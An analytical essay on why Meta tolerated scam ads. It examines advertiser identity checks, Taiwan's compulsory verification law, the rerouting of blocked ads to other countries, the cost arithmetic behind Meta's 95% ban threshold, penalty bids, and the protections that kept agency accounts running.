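Fraudsters can also leave the claim of authorisation out of the ad. According to Reuters articles republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, prosecutors in Illinois described a scheme in March 2025 in which Facebook and Instagram ads led people into WhatsApp groups. The groups' organisers, who were in China, posed as US-based investment advisers and persuaded victims to buy a Chinese stock at vastly inflated prices. The FBI seized $214 million. Meta said it had cooperated with the authorities and removed thousands of accounts.

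Someone could have exposed the false advisers by checking their names against a register, but only after the conversation moved to WhatsApp. An ad that invites people to a chat about shares might not name a firm. The platform could still catch it by treating the invitation as a financial ad and requiring authorisation before it runs. Meta's current ban on American investment ads that ask people to continue by direct message is cruder but probably more reliable.

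### Scams that Meta's rules allowed

Registers can't help with scams that involve no regulated product. In autumn 2024, for example, Singapore's police reported to Meta ads for fake concert tickets and job ads placed by impostors.

Those scams depended on facts outside the ad, such as whether the seller had any tickets or the employer had any jobs. But the police had already identified them as scams, so Meta had the missing information and still found that 77% of the police's 146 examples broke no rule. Since Meta writes its own policies, it could have made a credible police report sufficient grounds for removal. This part of the gap between Meta's rules and the harm caused by ads therefore seems to reflect tolerance more than ignorance.

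Better classifiers could make the problem worse. Platforms train them on reviewers' past decisions, and a reviewer who followed Meta's policy would have marked about 112 of the police's examples as acceptable. A model trained on those decisions would learn to approve similar scams, and an accuracy test against the same policy would count each approval as correct.

The crypto ads from the account posing as Canada's prime minister should have been easier to judge. Meta could have settled the question by asking the prime minister's office. It also had experience with this kind of fraud, having told staff in 2022 to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands. Its policies in April 2025 still didn't cover the account, though some other rule or check evidently caught the ads eventually.

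The police chose the examples behind the Singapore figure, and they may have sent mainly scams that Meta had already left up. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many scams Meta's policies miss in general.

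## Whether verifying advertisers stops scam ads or moves them

Banning a fraudulent advertiser achieves little if the same people can open another account with a new email address. In 2022 Meta analysed its newly active advertisers and found that 70% were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, according to the Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management. Low-quality products aren't necessarily banned, so the 70% is not a fraud rate. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company routinely disables such accounts, some of them on the day they open.

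Before Taiwan had a verification law, its police ordered platforms to remove more than 100,000 investment scam ads, but a legislator complained that the same ads later reappeared, according to the Taipei Times' *Ministry to build fraud-reporting system*.

### What an identity check costs a fraudster

Advertiser verification ties each account to a person or company that the platform can recognise again. To return, a banned fraudster needs a new identity as well as a new email address, and will buy the identity only if the next account earns more than the identity costs.

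Verifying advertisers and detecting scam accounts sooner can together stop a fraud ring that neither measure would stop alone. Suppose an account earns the ring $300 before the platform bans it. If verification forces the ring to buy a $100 identity for each account, it still makes $200 per account. If better detection instead cuts each account's earnings to $80, a ring that doesn't have to buy identities still makes money. With both measures in place, the ring loses $20 per account.

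The price of an identity depends on what proof the platform requires. Taiwan's rules allow several methods, with stricter checks for riskier advertisers, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners. The methods include digital signatures, one-time passcodes and comparison with a bank account, so "verified" can mean quite different things on different platforms. A passcode sent to a phone proves only that somebody has the phone, while a bank account match relies on the bank's own identity check.

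Fraudsters can fake an identity, steal one or rent one. Propellerfish, the consultancy Meta hired, found them preparing AI-made documents in case Meta asked for proof. In one theft, someone hijacked the Facebook account of a Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to run crypto scams, Fortune (2025) reported. Renting is harder to detect, because the account's owner may have passed the check with genuine documents. The platform then has a real name on file but doesn't know who is buying the ads. (Accounts that agencies and resellers run for clients create a similar gap.)

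### Verified accounts for rent on Google

Google began verifying advertisers in 2020, so its ads can show who gets through. Dekker (2025), in *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes software that searched Google over 24 days for the names of 605 brands combined with words such as "login" and "support". The software collected about 52,000 ads and followed them to their landing pages. Six automated checks flagged 4,160 of the ads, or 7.9%.

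Most of those ads did not harm the people who clicked. Affiliates had placed 3,781 of them on searches for a brand's name and sent people to the brand's real website through links that earned a commission. The brand therefore paid for customers who were already looking for it. Only 167 ads, about 0.3% of the total, led to phishing pages or fake technical support.

Nearly all the advertisers behind these more dangerous ads had passed Google's identity check. All ten advertisers that linked to domains at least five security vendors had labelled malicious were verified, as were 11 of the 12 whose ads displayed one web address and opened another. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, so the share verified might be similar in a random group of honest advertisers. On these small numbers, a user could tell almost nothing about whether an ad was safe from knowing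 that its advertiser was verified. The thesis doesn't show that the check was useless, because it can't show how many fraudsters gave up when Google asked for their documents.

Dekker then investigated some of the advertisers with the most flagged ads. Several had no company website, yet had run tens of thousands of campaigns for many different products. In social media groups with thousands of members, people openly offered access to accounts under some of these advertisers' names, for cryptocurrency and a service fee. The companies may not have known, since someone could have hijacked their accounts.

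An account that serves many renters spreads the cost of one identity check across all of them, which undermines the arithmetic in the example above. But the account is also easier to spot, because a platform can notice that a company with no website is advertising dozens of unrelated brands, even without knowing who the renters are.

### Taiwan makes verification compulsory

Taiwan is the most useful test of verification because the government made it compulsory for every advertiser and Meta measured the results. In 2023 Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but regulators were still dissatisfied months later. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024 extended this requirement to all advertisers. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which enforces the act, says it applies to six services run by Google, Meta,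 TikTok and the messaging company LINE.

Since January 2025 these companies have had to verify the identities of both the advertiser and whoever pays for the ad, and show those identities to users. When the police or the ministry report a suspected scam ad, the platform has 24 hours to remove or block it. It must also suspend the advertiser's account for a reasonable period. If it fails to act, a court can hold it jointly liable with the advertiser for victims' losses.

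Meta staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan had threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits there, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify advertisers before the deadlines. According to its documents, Meta could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks, so technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the earlier delay.

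In June 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$15 million (about $500,000) over 23 cases in which Facebook had failed to disclose who sponsored an ad, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. That is about $22,000 a case, roughly an eighth of what Meta's staff had feared. The cases suggest that Meta's checks or records still had gaps six months after the duty began.

Another fine, of NT$2.5 million, was for removing ads too slowly. Taipei's city government had been sending Meta lists of scam addresses on paper, and Meta said that staff mixed up characters such as 1 and I, or 0 and O, when typing them in. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows* describes the episode and the ministry's decision to move the reports online.

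In August 2026 the ministry fined Meta another NT$10 million in a single day for failures in labelling AI-generated likenesses and handling scam ads. Meta replied that it had handled more than 99% of reported addresses within 24 hours, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. Opposition lawmakers think the penalties are far too light. They put the average at NT$31,000 (about $1,000) a case, compared with fraud losses of NT$164.3 billion over two years (三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*).

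### Why one figure is 96% and the other 29%

The ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Both figures could be right because they measure different things.

The ministry's figure reflects everything Taiwan did, including fast removal, a portal where the public can report ads, and the government's own AI scans of Meta's platforms. In June 2025 the ministry credited those scans with cutting fake celebrity ads from more than 30,000 a week to fewer than 1,000, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Meta's tests covered only verification. If Taiwan started with 1,000 scam ads, a 29% cut would leave 710 and a 96% cut would leave 40, so the other measures would have to remove 94% of the ads left after verification. If the two figures describe roughly the same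 kind of ad, verification contributed less to the fall than the other measures did.

A later release from the Ministry of Digital Affairs compares an average week in June 2026 with the worst week of 2024, and some of any fall from a peak would have happened anyway. The ministry also counts only the ads that its scans recognise, so a fraudster who found new wording could keep advertising without being counted.

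Other official counts give a less dramatic picture.

| What officials counted | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk investment ads found by the ministry's scans, per week | 77,484 (peak, 2024) | about 388 (June 2026) | down 99% |
| Scam ads on Meta in police figures, per quarter | 46,517 (Q2 2024) | 26,074 (Q2 2025) | down 44% |
| Scam ads on Google in police figures, per quarter | 1,466 (Q2 2024) | 418 (Q2 2025) | down 71% |
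| Scam reports on Meta and Google gathered by the financial regulator, January to May | about 21,800 (2024) | 23,330 (2025) | up 7% |

The 2024 figures, from the police anti-fraud site (165全民防騙網's *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024)), count investment scam ads that police asked the companies to remove. The 2025 figures, from the Taipei Times (2025), count scam ads the companies took down, so the two sets are not fully comparable. Reports to the financial regulator, which 陳 (2025) covered for a Taiwanese financial news site, can rise simply because officials or the public look harder.

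Google had accepted financial ads in Taiwan only from licensed firms since 2022, according to 劉 (2024). The new identity rule therefore changed less for Google than for Meta, yet Google's scam ad count fell further. Something other than verification was probably reducing scam ads on both platforms, although Google's numbers were small to begin with.

Fraudsters also kept trying. Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or about 380,000 a month, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. It removed more than 3.1 million in the first half of 2026 alone, or over 500,000 a month, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026). Meta may have become better at catching scam ads, but the identity check clearly hadn't driven fraud rings away. The ministry still lists "frequent rotation of accounts" among their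 tactics, and it wants platforms to do more to stop banned advertisers from returning.

The long-term effect of verification could be larger or smaller than 29%. Bans should become more effective as a platform's list of known fraudsters grows, but the trade in rented accounts could grow too.

### Where the blocked ads went

Meta lets an advertiser aim one campaign at several countries, and its software decides how often to show the ads in each. When Taiwan's rule blocked an unverified advertiser there, the software showed the ads more often in the other countries. A Meta document from March 2025 noted that the revenue "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the same "would go for harm as well".

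Suppose a fraud ring spends $1,000 a day on ads, split equally among Taiwan and four other countries. After Taiwan blocks it, the ring spends $250 a day in each of the other four instead of $200. Its total spending and Meta's revenue from it don't change, but a regulator who looked only at Taiwan would see the ring's scam ads disappear and consider the block a complete success.

The actual shift was incomplete, since Reuters reported that Meta recovered much, but not all, of the lost revenue. Some scams are also hard to move to another country. A fake endorsement from a Taiwanese television host would fool few people in Brazil, while a generic pitch for a crypto trading robot could run almost anywhere.

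Fraudsters may also have changed what they sell. King of Computer Media reported in a headline that one-page shopping scams in Taiwan rose 733% in the first half of 2026. The rise may have started from a small base, and it doesn't prove that investment fraudsters were behind it, but it is a reason not to judge the law by investment ads alone.

Compulsory verification reduced banned ads where it applied, as the missing-facts explanation predicts, but many of the ads moved to other countries. Meta's staff concluded that verification had to be "enforced globally" or the company would only be relocating scams. According to briefing notes prepared for chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, regulators in the newly affected countries would probably crack down too. Reuters couldn't establish whether he saw the notes.

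Meta could have limited the rerouting without verifying every advertiser worldwide. When an advertiser targets Taiwan and then fails or avoids the identity check, Meta has reason to examine the rest of its campaign, and could pause the campaign everywhere until the advertiser passes. This would annoy some honest exporters who would rather give up advertising in Taiwan than submit documents. Still, Meta's staff knew that the harm was moving with the ads, so ignorance doesn't explain why the software kept rerouting them. This is some of the better evidence that Meta tolerated the ads.

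Later national rules have much the same weakness, because fraudsters turned away in one country can still target places with no such rule. In October 2025 Meta announced verification for advertisers who reach people in Thailand and meet its "risk criteria", including those running global campaigns (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). Advertisers that didn't comply within seven days could no longer reach Thai users, according to PPC Land (2026). In India, Meta asks investment advertisers for their registration with the securities regulator unless they are exempt (Meta, 2025).

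### What it would cost Meta to check everyone

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, because it would have to block advertisers that didn't verify. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is up to $7.9 billion a year. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted at least $20 for each one, which Meta's staff considered too expensive. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process took too long. Managers also worried that fewer businesses would pay for a verified badge, which costs as much as $349.99 a month, once all advertisers had to verify.

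Part of the lost revenue would come from fraudulent ads, which the policy is meant to remove. Before Taiwan's rule, Meta calculated that about 18% of its advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. The rest of the loss would come from honest advertisers who didn't have the right documents or didn't make the effort to verify.

Stone's reply that verification is "not a silver bullet" is fair. According to one Meta analysis, unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If those figures are totals, a third of the problem came from advertisers who had already identified themselves, and that third would remain even if every unverified advertiser left. But a measure that cuts scam ads by up to 29% almost immediately is still very good, and in the documents Meta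 objected mostly to the price.

Google's and Meta's figures for verification coverage are hard to compare. Google's figure of more than 90% is a share of its advertisers, while Meta's target of 90% by the end of 2026 is a share of its revenue. Verified advertisers supplied 55% of Meta's revenue in 2024. Big brands spend the most and are easy to identify, so Meta could reach its target with many small accounts still unverified.

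In November 2026 Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, said that 50% of the company's advertisers were verified (Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026)). It isn't clear whether she meant worldwide or only in Turkey. If worldwide, half were still unverified six weeks before the deadline, though their share of revenue may have been different.

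Meta says the expansion will cover the highest-risk categories and leave out low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop". Asked why the goal wasn't 100%, it told The Record that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". That approach works only if Meta can reliably tell low-risk businesses from fraudsters posing as them. The betting sites in Indonesia that advertised pomegranates, for example, would presumably have been classed as low-risk. The unverified 10% would be worth about $16 billion on 2024 revenue. PPC Land notes that Meta once projected it would earn the same amount that year from ads for scams and banned goods.

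Meta hasn't said what its checks will involve. In a November 2024 strategy document, staff saw an advantage in verifying advertisers voluntarily before governments required it, because Meta could then "set our own definitions of verification". They planned to announce universal verification in 2025, but the leadership changed its mind. The documents also describe a "playbook" for countries that were considering a mandate. Meta would offer voluntary verification a year ahead, require it of "new and risky" advertisers six months later, and ask for an extension if the country still imposed a mandate. Starting with new and risky advertisers is good policy, given what Meta found in 2022, but using it to postpone wider verification is harder to defend. Stone denies that Meta tried to stall or weaken regulation.

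### The European Commission's preliminary finding

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission said millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the European Union. Meta had named the risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and the Commission said the risk "remained largely unchanged" throughout.

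The Commission says that Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures against fake accounts that post scam ads in large volumes, often automatically. It gives advertiser verification as an example of what Meta could do, but does not require it for everyone. Checking identities would make such accounts more expensive. The Commission also criticises the tools Meta gives users to report scam ads. BEUC, the consumer organisation whose evidence went to the Commission, says Meta "rejected nearly 43%" of ads flagged as illegal, apparently meaning that it rejected the complaints and left the ads up.

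*Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Stone wrote "We flat out reject this" on X and pointed out that the findings were not conclusive. He said the Commission had overlooked work that users don't see, including the removal of 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This doesn't really answer the complaint, because the 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed and excludes those it never caught, and because a ring that can replace its accounts can also replace its ads.

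Meta can now examine the Commission's file and respond. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. By Meta's estimates, universal verification could cost about as much in its first year, with $2 billion to carry it out and up to $7.9 billion in lost revenue. Because the lost revenue might recur every year and the Commission rarely has reason to impose the maximum fine, a company that looked only at the money might still prefer to risk the fine.

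### Who pays when a victim loses money

Governments can also make platforms pay for scam losses. Meta estimated internally that such liability in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion. The table compares the main duties and who bears the losses when a scam succeeds.

| | Duty on platforms | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Verify all advertisers and payers; remove reported scam ads within 24 hours | The platform can be jointly liable if it fails to act on a report |
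| Singapore | Verify advertisers; in some cases use facial recognition against impersonation | A 2024 framework can make banks and telecoms companies cover some phishing losses, but not platforms |
| European Union | Assess and reduce the risk of scam ads | Under payment rules that negotiators agreed in November 2025, a platform that leaves reported fraud online must repay payment firms that refund victims |
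| United Kingdom | The Online Safety Act 2023 contains a duty on the largest services to keep fraudulent ads from users | Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund many victims of fraudulent bank transfers; the refund rules do not charge platforms |
| Australia | The Scams Prevention Framework, a 2025 law, requires reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams in sectors the government designates | Victims can seek compensation from a designated business that broke its duties |

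Britain published a new fraud strategy in March 2026 that would shift more responsibility to technology companies, but critics cited by The Record said it added no substantial obligations.

A platform required by law to verify advertisers still has a reason to choose the cheapest check that satisfies the regulator. If that check accepts rented accounts, victims can lose money even though the platform has complied. Liability for those losses gives the platform a reason to use a check that works, and lets it spend more on detection where that would prevent more fraud.

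In Taiwan, and under the European payment rules, platforms can become liable for a fraudulent ad only after someone has reported it to them. That encourages fast removal but does little to stop ads that reach victims within a few hours. Australia's approach could cover those ads too, because a victim can argue that the platform should have taken reasonable steps before anyone complained. That argument might be hard to rebut if the platform had let an unverified new advertiser promise guaranteed investment returns.

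## How certain a platform must be before it acts

Even with better models and identity checks, a platform will suspect some advertisers of fraud without being sure. How much suspicion justifies a ban depends on how much harm it would do to ban an honest advertiser, compared with letting a fraudulent one keep running ads.

### The threshold as a ratio of costs

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability *p* that an advertiser is a fraudster, and that its scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the advertisers it scores at 80% are fraudsters. Let C_false be the cost of banning an honest advertiser and C_miss the cost of leaving a fraudster alone.

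A ban is a mistake only if the advertiser is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the advertiser is a fraudster, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. The platform should ban the advertiser when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

or, solving for *p*, when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a wrongful ban and a missed fraudster are equally harmful, the threshold for a ban is 50% certainty that the advertiser is a fraudster. If a wrongful ban is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%.

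We can also use the formula to infer the ratio of C_false to C_miss from a platform's threshold. The 95% threshold that Reuters found at Meta corresponds to a C_false 19 times C_miss, so under Meta's rule one wrongful ban counts as much as 19 missed fraudsters.

That ratio applies to an advertiser right at the threshold, and it falls as the score falls. Of 1,000 advertisers with scores spread evenly between 80% and 95%, about 875 would be fraudsters and 125 honest. Under Meta's rule all 1,000 can keep advertising, which means seven fraudsters stay for each honest firm that avoids a wrongful ban.

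All of this assumes that Meta's scores are calibrated, which outsiders can't check. If only 80% of the advertisers it scores at 95% are fraudsters, the implied ratio is 4 to 1 and the rule is much easier to defend.

### Is a wrongful ban as bad as 19 missed fraudsters?

A small shop that finds most of its customers on Instagram can lose its income on the day of a wrongful ban. It still owes rent and wages while it appeals, may not know what it is accused of, and may lose its Christmas season. A fraud ring expects bans and keeps spare accounts. If it is back in two days, the ban has prevented only two days of fraud. C_miss should therefore include only the harm that a ban would prevent, which may be small.

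This is a good argument for a high threshold, and Meta seems to have taken it seriously. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) quotes a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the company had emphasised "the avoidance of erroneous ad takedowns over safety concerns".

Whether a ratio of 19 to 1 is justified depends on the fraud. The figures below are invented and assume that every wrongful ban costs an honest business $20,000.

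| Victims' losses that a ban would prevent | Threshold |
|---|---|
| $500 (a fake shop that complaints would soon have closed) | 98% |
| $1,053 | 95% |
| $5,000 | 80% |
| $100,000 (a fake investment fund) | 17% |

A 95% threshold could be about right for petty fraud but far too high for investment fraud. A widow in San José lost nearly $1 million in a scam that began on Facebook and moved to WhatsApp, according to the county's complaint. If a ban would have prevented a loss of that size, a 95% threshold makes sense only if a wrongful ban costs an honest business about $19 million.

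Reuters reported that in 2022 Meta classed scam ads as "low severity", a bad experience for users, which makes its ratio easier to understand. If a company sees a scam ad as mainly an annoyance, it would accept many of them to avoid ruining one legitimate shop with a mistaken ban.

Santa Clara County argues that scam ads also hurt honest advertisers by taking ad space from them and raising the price of what remains. That harm is part of C_miss, so a high threshold protects honest businesses less than it first appears to.

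The better defence of a 95% threshold is that a platform has options besides banning a suspect. Suppose that banning an honest firm and missing a fraudster each cost $20,000, so a platform that can only ban or do nothing should ban above 50%. Now suppose it can also pause a suspect's ads until the advertiser passes an identity check, which costs an honest firm $1,000 and prevents 80% of a fraudster's harm. By the same arithmetic, pausing is worthwhile for anyone who scores above 6%, and banning is better than pausing only above 83%.

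A platform can be slow to ban advertisers if it has a good measure short of a ban and uses it early and often. Meta's main measure of this kind is the penalty bid.

### Which fraudsters a penalty bid prices out

In its ad auction, Meta adds a "quality" value to each advertiser's offer, based partly on how relevant the ad is to the audience. In Santa Clara County's example, an ad with a $2 offer and a $2 quality value beats one with a $3 offer and a $0.50 quality value. Since 2024, a suspected fraudster has had to pay more than other advertisers to win.

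Suppose an ordinary advertiser pays $10 for a thousand views and Meta charges suspects $15. The table shows four suspects, one of them honest.

| Suspect | Earnings per 1,000 views | Profit at $10 | Profit at $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake discount shop | $12 | $2 | −$3 |
| Fake lender that collects fees in advance | $20 | $10 | $5 |
| Fake investment fund | $60 | $50 | $45 |
| Honest shop, wrongly suspected | $14 | $4 | −$1 |

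The surcharge drives out the fake shop, which was barely making money, and the honest shop, which has thin margins like many real businesses. It has little effect on the investment fund. Meta would have to charge more than six times the ordinary price to make the fund's ads unprofitable, which would amount to a ban.

Real advertisers adjust more gradually, so the fund might buy somewhat fewer views at the higher price. But penalty bids are least effective against the fraudsters who take the most from each victim, and a 95% threshold was already hardest to justify for them. Scam reports fell in Meta's tests, but that doesn't show whether victims lost less money, because a report about a fake handbag counts the same as a report about a stolen pension.

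The two senators who called the surcharge a "scam tax" and Stone can both be right, because they are comparing the policy with different alternatives. In the example, Meta's revenue from the four suspects falls from $40 to $30, and it can sell the two empty spaces to someone else. Total ad revenue fell slightly in Meta's tests, so the company apparently earned less than it would have by doing nothing, but probably more than it would have by banning the suspects.

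One case in the documents is hard to excuse as uncertainty. In 2024 Meta found that more than half the ads run by Beijing Tengze Technology broke its rules on deceptive practices. The company was on an internal list of Meta's top 200 advertisers. Meta charged the company more and kept selling it ads, though it told Reuters that it later cut ties. Reporters who looked for the company's headquarters found that the address didn't exist.

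Santa Clara County goes too far when it argues that Meta "need only reject those scam ads" instead of charging more for them. At a score of 60%, two in five of the rejected advertisers would be honest. The county also alleges that Meta can move the 95% threshold to smooth its earnings or hit revenue targets. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that its lawyers think it is true but haven't yet produced proof. If they prove it, the debate about the harm from errors will matter much less, because Meta will have been setting the threshold to meet financial goals.

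### What the documents show, and Meta's answers

Reuters found other limits on enforcement besides the 95% rule. The table lists its main findings alongside what Meta said about them.

| Internal documents | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads. The true share was lower, but Stone declined to give it |
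| Users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, worth about $7 billion a year | The documents give a "selective view". Meta removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025, up to early November |
| In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
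| A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some "High Value Accounts" passed 500 strikes | Reuters quotes no specific answer |

The 10.1% figure is the least reliable of these. It covers illegal gambling and banned goods as well as scams, and Meta's objection that it also counted legitimate ads is plausible, since the figure was a quick internal estimate. Meta told several outlets, including Platformer, only that fraud brings in less than 10% of revenue. Still, managers trusted the estimate enough to base targets on it, aiming to reduce the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

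Santa Clara County points out that Meta could meet such targets just by growing. The figures partly support this. In 2024, 10.1% of revenue was $16.6 billion. Revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so the first target of 7.3% would have been $14.7 billion. Hitting it would have cut the share by 28% but the dollar amount by only 12%.

The figure of 15 billion a day is almost certainly the number of times users saw an ad, so it can't be compared with the number of ads Meta removed. Meta's apps have about 3.56 billion daily users, so the average is roughly four views a day per user.

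The revenue limit, about $135 million for the half-year, matters more than either figure for judging whether Meta tolerated fraud. Meta was earning $3.5 billion per half-year from scam ads that it thought carried "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. Even if the team had acted against no honest advertisers, it could have removed only about 4% of that revenue before reaching the limit.

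The $135 million limit covered revenue from scam ads as well as from "benign" ads blocked by mistake, according to the manager in charge. A company worried about wrongful bans could have limited only those. Under this limit, even a team that made no mistakes would have had to stop after blocking $135 million of fraud, and it would have reached that total fastest by banning the biggest fraudsters. If staff treated the figure as a loose forecast, as Stone's answer implies, it may have prevented very few bans. But the manager, who wrote "Let's be cautious", described it as one of several "specific revenue guardrails".

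Meta's rule of waiting for eight strikes before acting against a small advertiser looks lenient even by its own standard, though it is hard to call the rule unreasonable without knowing how Meta's flags work. Suppose one advertiser in ten is a fraudster, and a fraudster is three times as likely as an honest firm to attract each flag. If the flags are independent, five of them raise the probability of fraud from 10% to 96%. In practice, a classifier may repeat the same mistake on similar ads, so five might not be enough.

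The 500 strikes are also partly excusable, because an honest retailer that runs 100,000 ads would collect 500 flags if Meta's software wrongly flagged one ad in 200. Strikes should be counted as a share of the ads an advertiser runs. Some large accounts might look fine by that measure, but Beijing Tengze would not, because more than half its ads were in violation.

### How protection from mistakes became an opening in China

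China blocks Meta's platforms but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta reaches these advertisers mostly through 11 large agencies, which earn a commission of about 10%. The large agencies share their accounts with smaller ones, which bring in advertisers that Meta never deals with.

Meta gives large agencies' accounts a protection known internally as "mistake prevention". Meta often takes down an ad from an ordinary account as soon as its software flags it, but a flagged ad from a protected account keeps running until a person reviews it. The review can take days, and may never happen if staff are busy.

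The intention was reasonable, because a large agency serves many honest exporters and software makes mistakes that a person would catch. But a flagged ad that stays up keeps reaching users until the review ends. Suppose Meta's software flags an ad that is 80% likely to be fraudulent, gets 50,000 views a day, and takes three days to review. Leaving it up gives a probable fraudster 150,000 more views, while pausing it carries a 20% chance that an honest exporter loses three days of advertising. Because Meta left flagged ads up, its slow reviews exposed users to more fraud.

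If fraudsters can make their money before the review takes place, they don't need to pass it. Meta's staff understood this, and one document describes the delay before review as "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

Agencies sold this protection because it was valuable. One official partner promised clients an "80% lower chance of suspension" than elsewhere. Meta had given the accounts special treatment because of its relationship with the large agency, but the ads came from advertisers two steps removed, whom Meta didn't know and who had done nothing to earn that trust.

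The consultancy Propellerfish warned Meta that Meta's "own behaviour and policies" were encouraging corruption in this market. It found that Google required thorough identity checks for Chinese advertisers and that TikTok was stricter than Meta. Its report is one of the few direct comparisons of the platforms, though part of it relies on what would-be abusers told an undercover consultant.

### The crackdown that Meta ended

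Meta's special anti-fraud team cut the share of the company's China sales that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. At 2024 sales of $18.4 billion, a cut of that size would cost Meta about $1.8 billion a year.

Late in 2024, the team was "asked to pause" after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to one document. Meta then disbanded the team, let new Chinese agencies in again and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. The banned share then rose back to about 16%.

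Stone said that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered the team's closure and that Meta's automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before anyone saw them.

There was no comparison group, and Meta changed several things at once, so the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the team. But the share fell when Meta made an effort and rose when it stopped, so it would be hard to argue from this that Meta lacked the means to detect the ads. In February 2025 managers stopped trying to bring Chinese ads into line with the rest of the world and chose instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this freed resources for the highest-risk harms elsewhere. That is a legitimate reason if those resources protected people more there, but Meta hasn't published anything that would show whether they did.

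Lazarus reports that Meta reinstated 4,000 of the smaller agencies in late 2024, which brought in $240 million a year. Meta found that about half of this revenue came from ads that broke its safety rules, and Stone said Meta stopped admitting new agencies again before the end of the year. In early 2025 Meta also began paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads, whereas Leathern, the former Facebook director, would have dropped the worst agencies.

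An exchange from May 2025 shows how Meta staff handled a case where they had plenty of evidence. They had found 800 accounts that produced $28 million of violating ads in a month, more than 75% of it through protected accounts. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing a small number of accounts that human reviewers had found to be running overwhelmingly banned ads. These accounted for $2.8 million of the total. Safety staff first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for ad growth wouldn't object.

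Tolerance explains that last step better than fear of harming honest advertisers does, since people had already looked at the accounts and knew what they were. Stone said that the numbers in the document weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

### The reporter's ads

Before placing his test ads in November 2025, Horwitz told three agencies he wanted to run ads that broke Meta's rules. All three agreed and charged a slightly higher commission. The weekly return he advertised compounds to more than 14,000% a year, yet Meta began approving the ads within 20 minutes. They reached users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and over four days drew more than a hundred clicks and about three dozen inquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told everyone who wrote to him that he was a journalist.

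In an early test outside the agency system, Horwitz confirmed that Meta often shuts down flagged ads immediately. His ads from protected agency accounts ran, which suggests that the protection made the difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Horwitz doesn't report whether Meta's software flagged those ads. If it did, the protection kept them up, which would support the explanation that Meta tolerates such ads. If it didn't, the software missed one of the most obvious promises in investment fraud, which would support the companies' view that detection needs to improve.

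### What a missed fraudster costs Meta

The threshold depends heavily on whose costs go into the formula. Suppose a fraudster takes $50,000 from victims and spends $10,000 of it on Meta ads. A wrongful ban costs an honest business $15,000 and costs Meta $5,000 in lost advertising. If everyone's losses count, the threshold is 20,000 / (20,000 + 50,000), or 29%. If Meta counts only its own money, it gains $10,000 by missing the fraudster, and no score is high enough to justify a ban.

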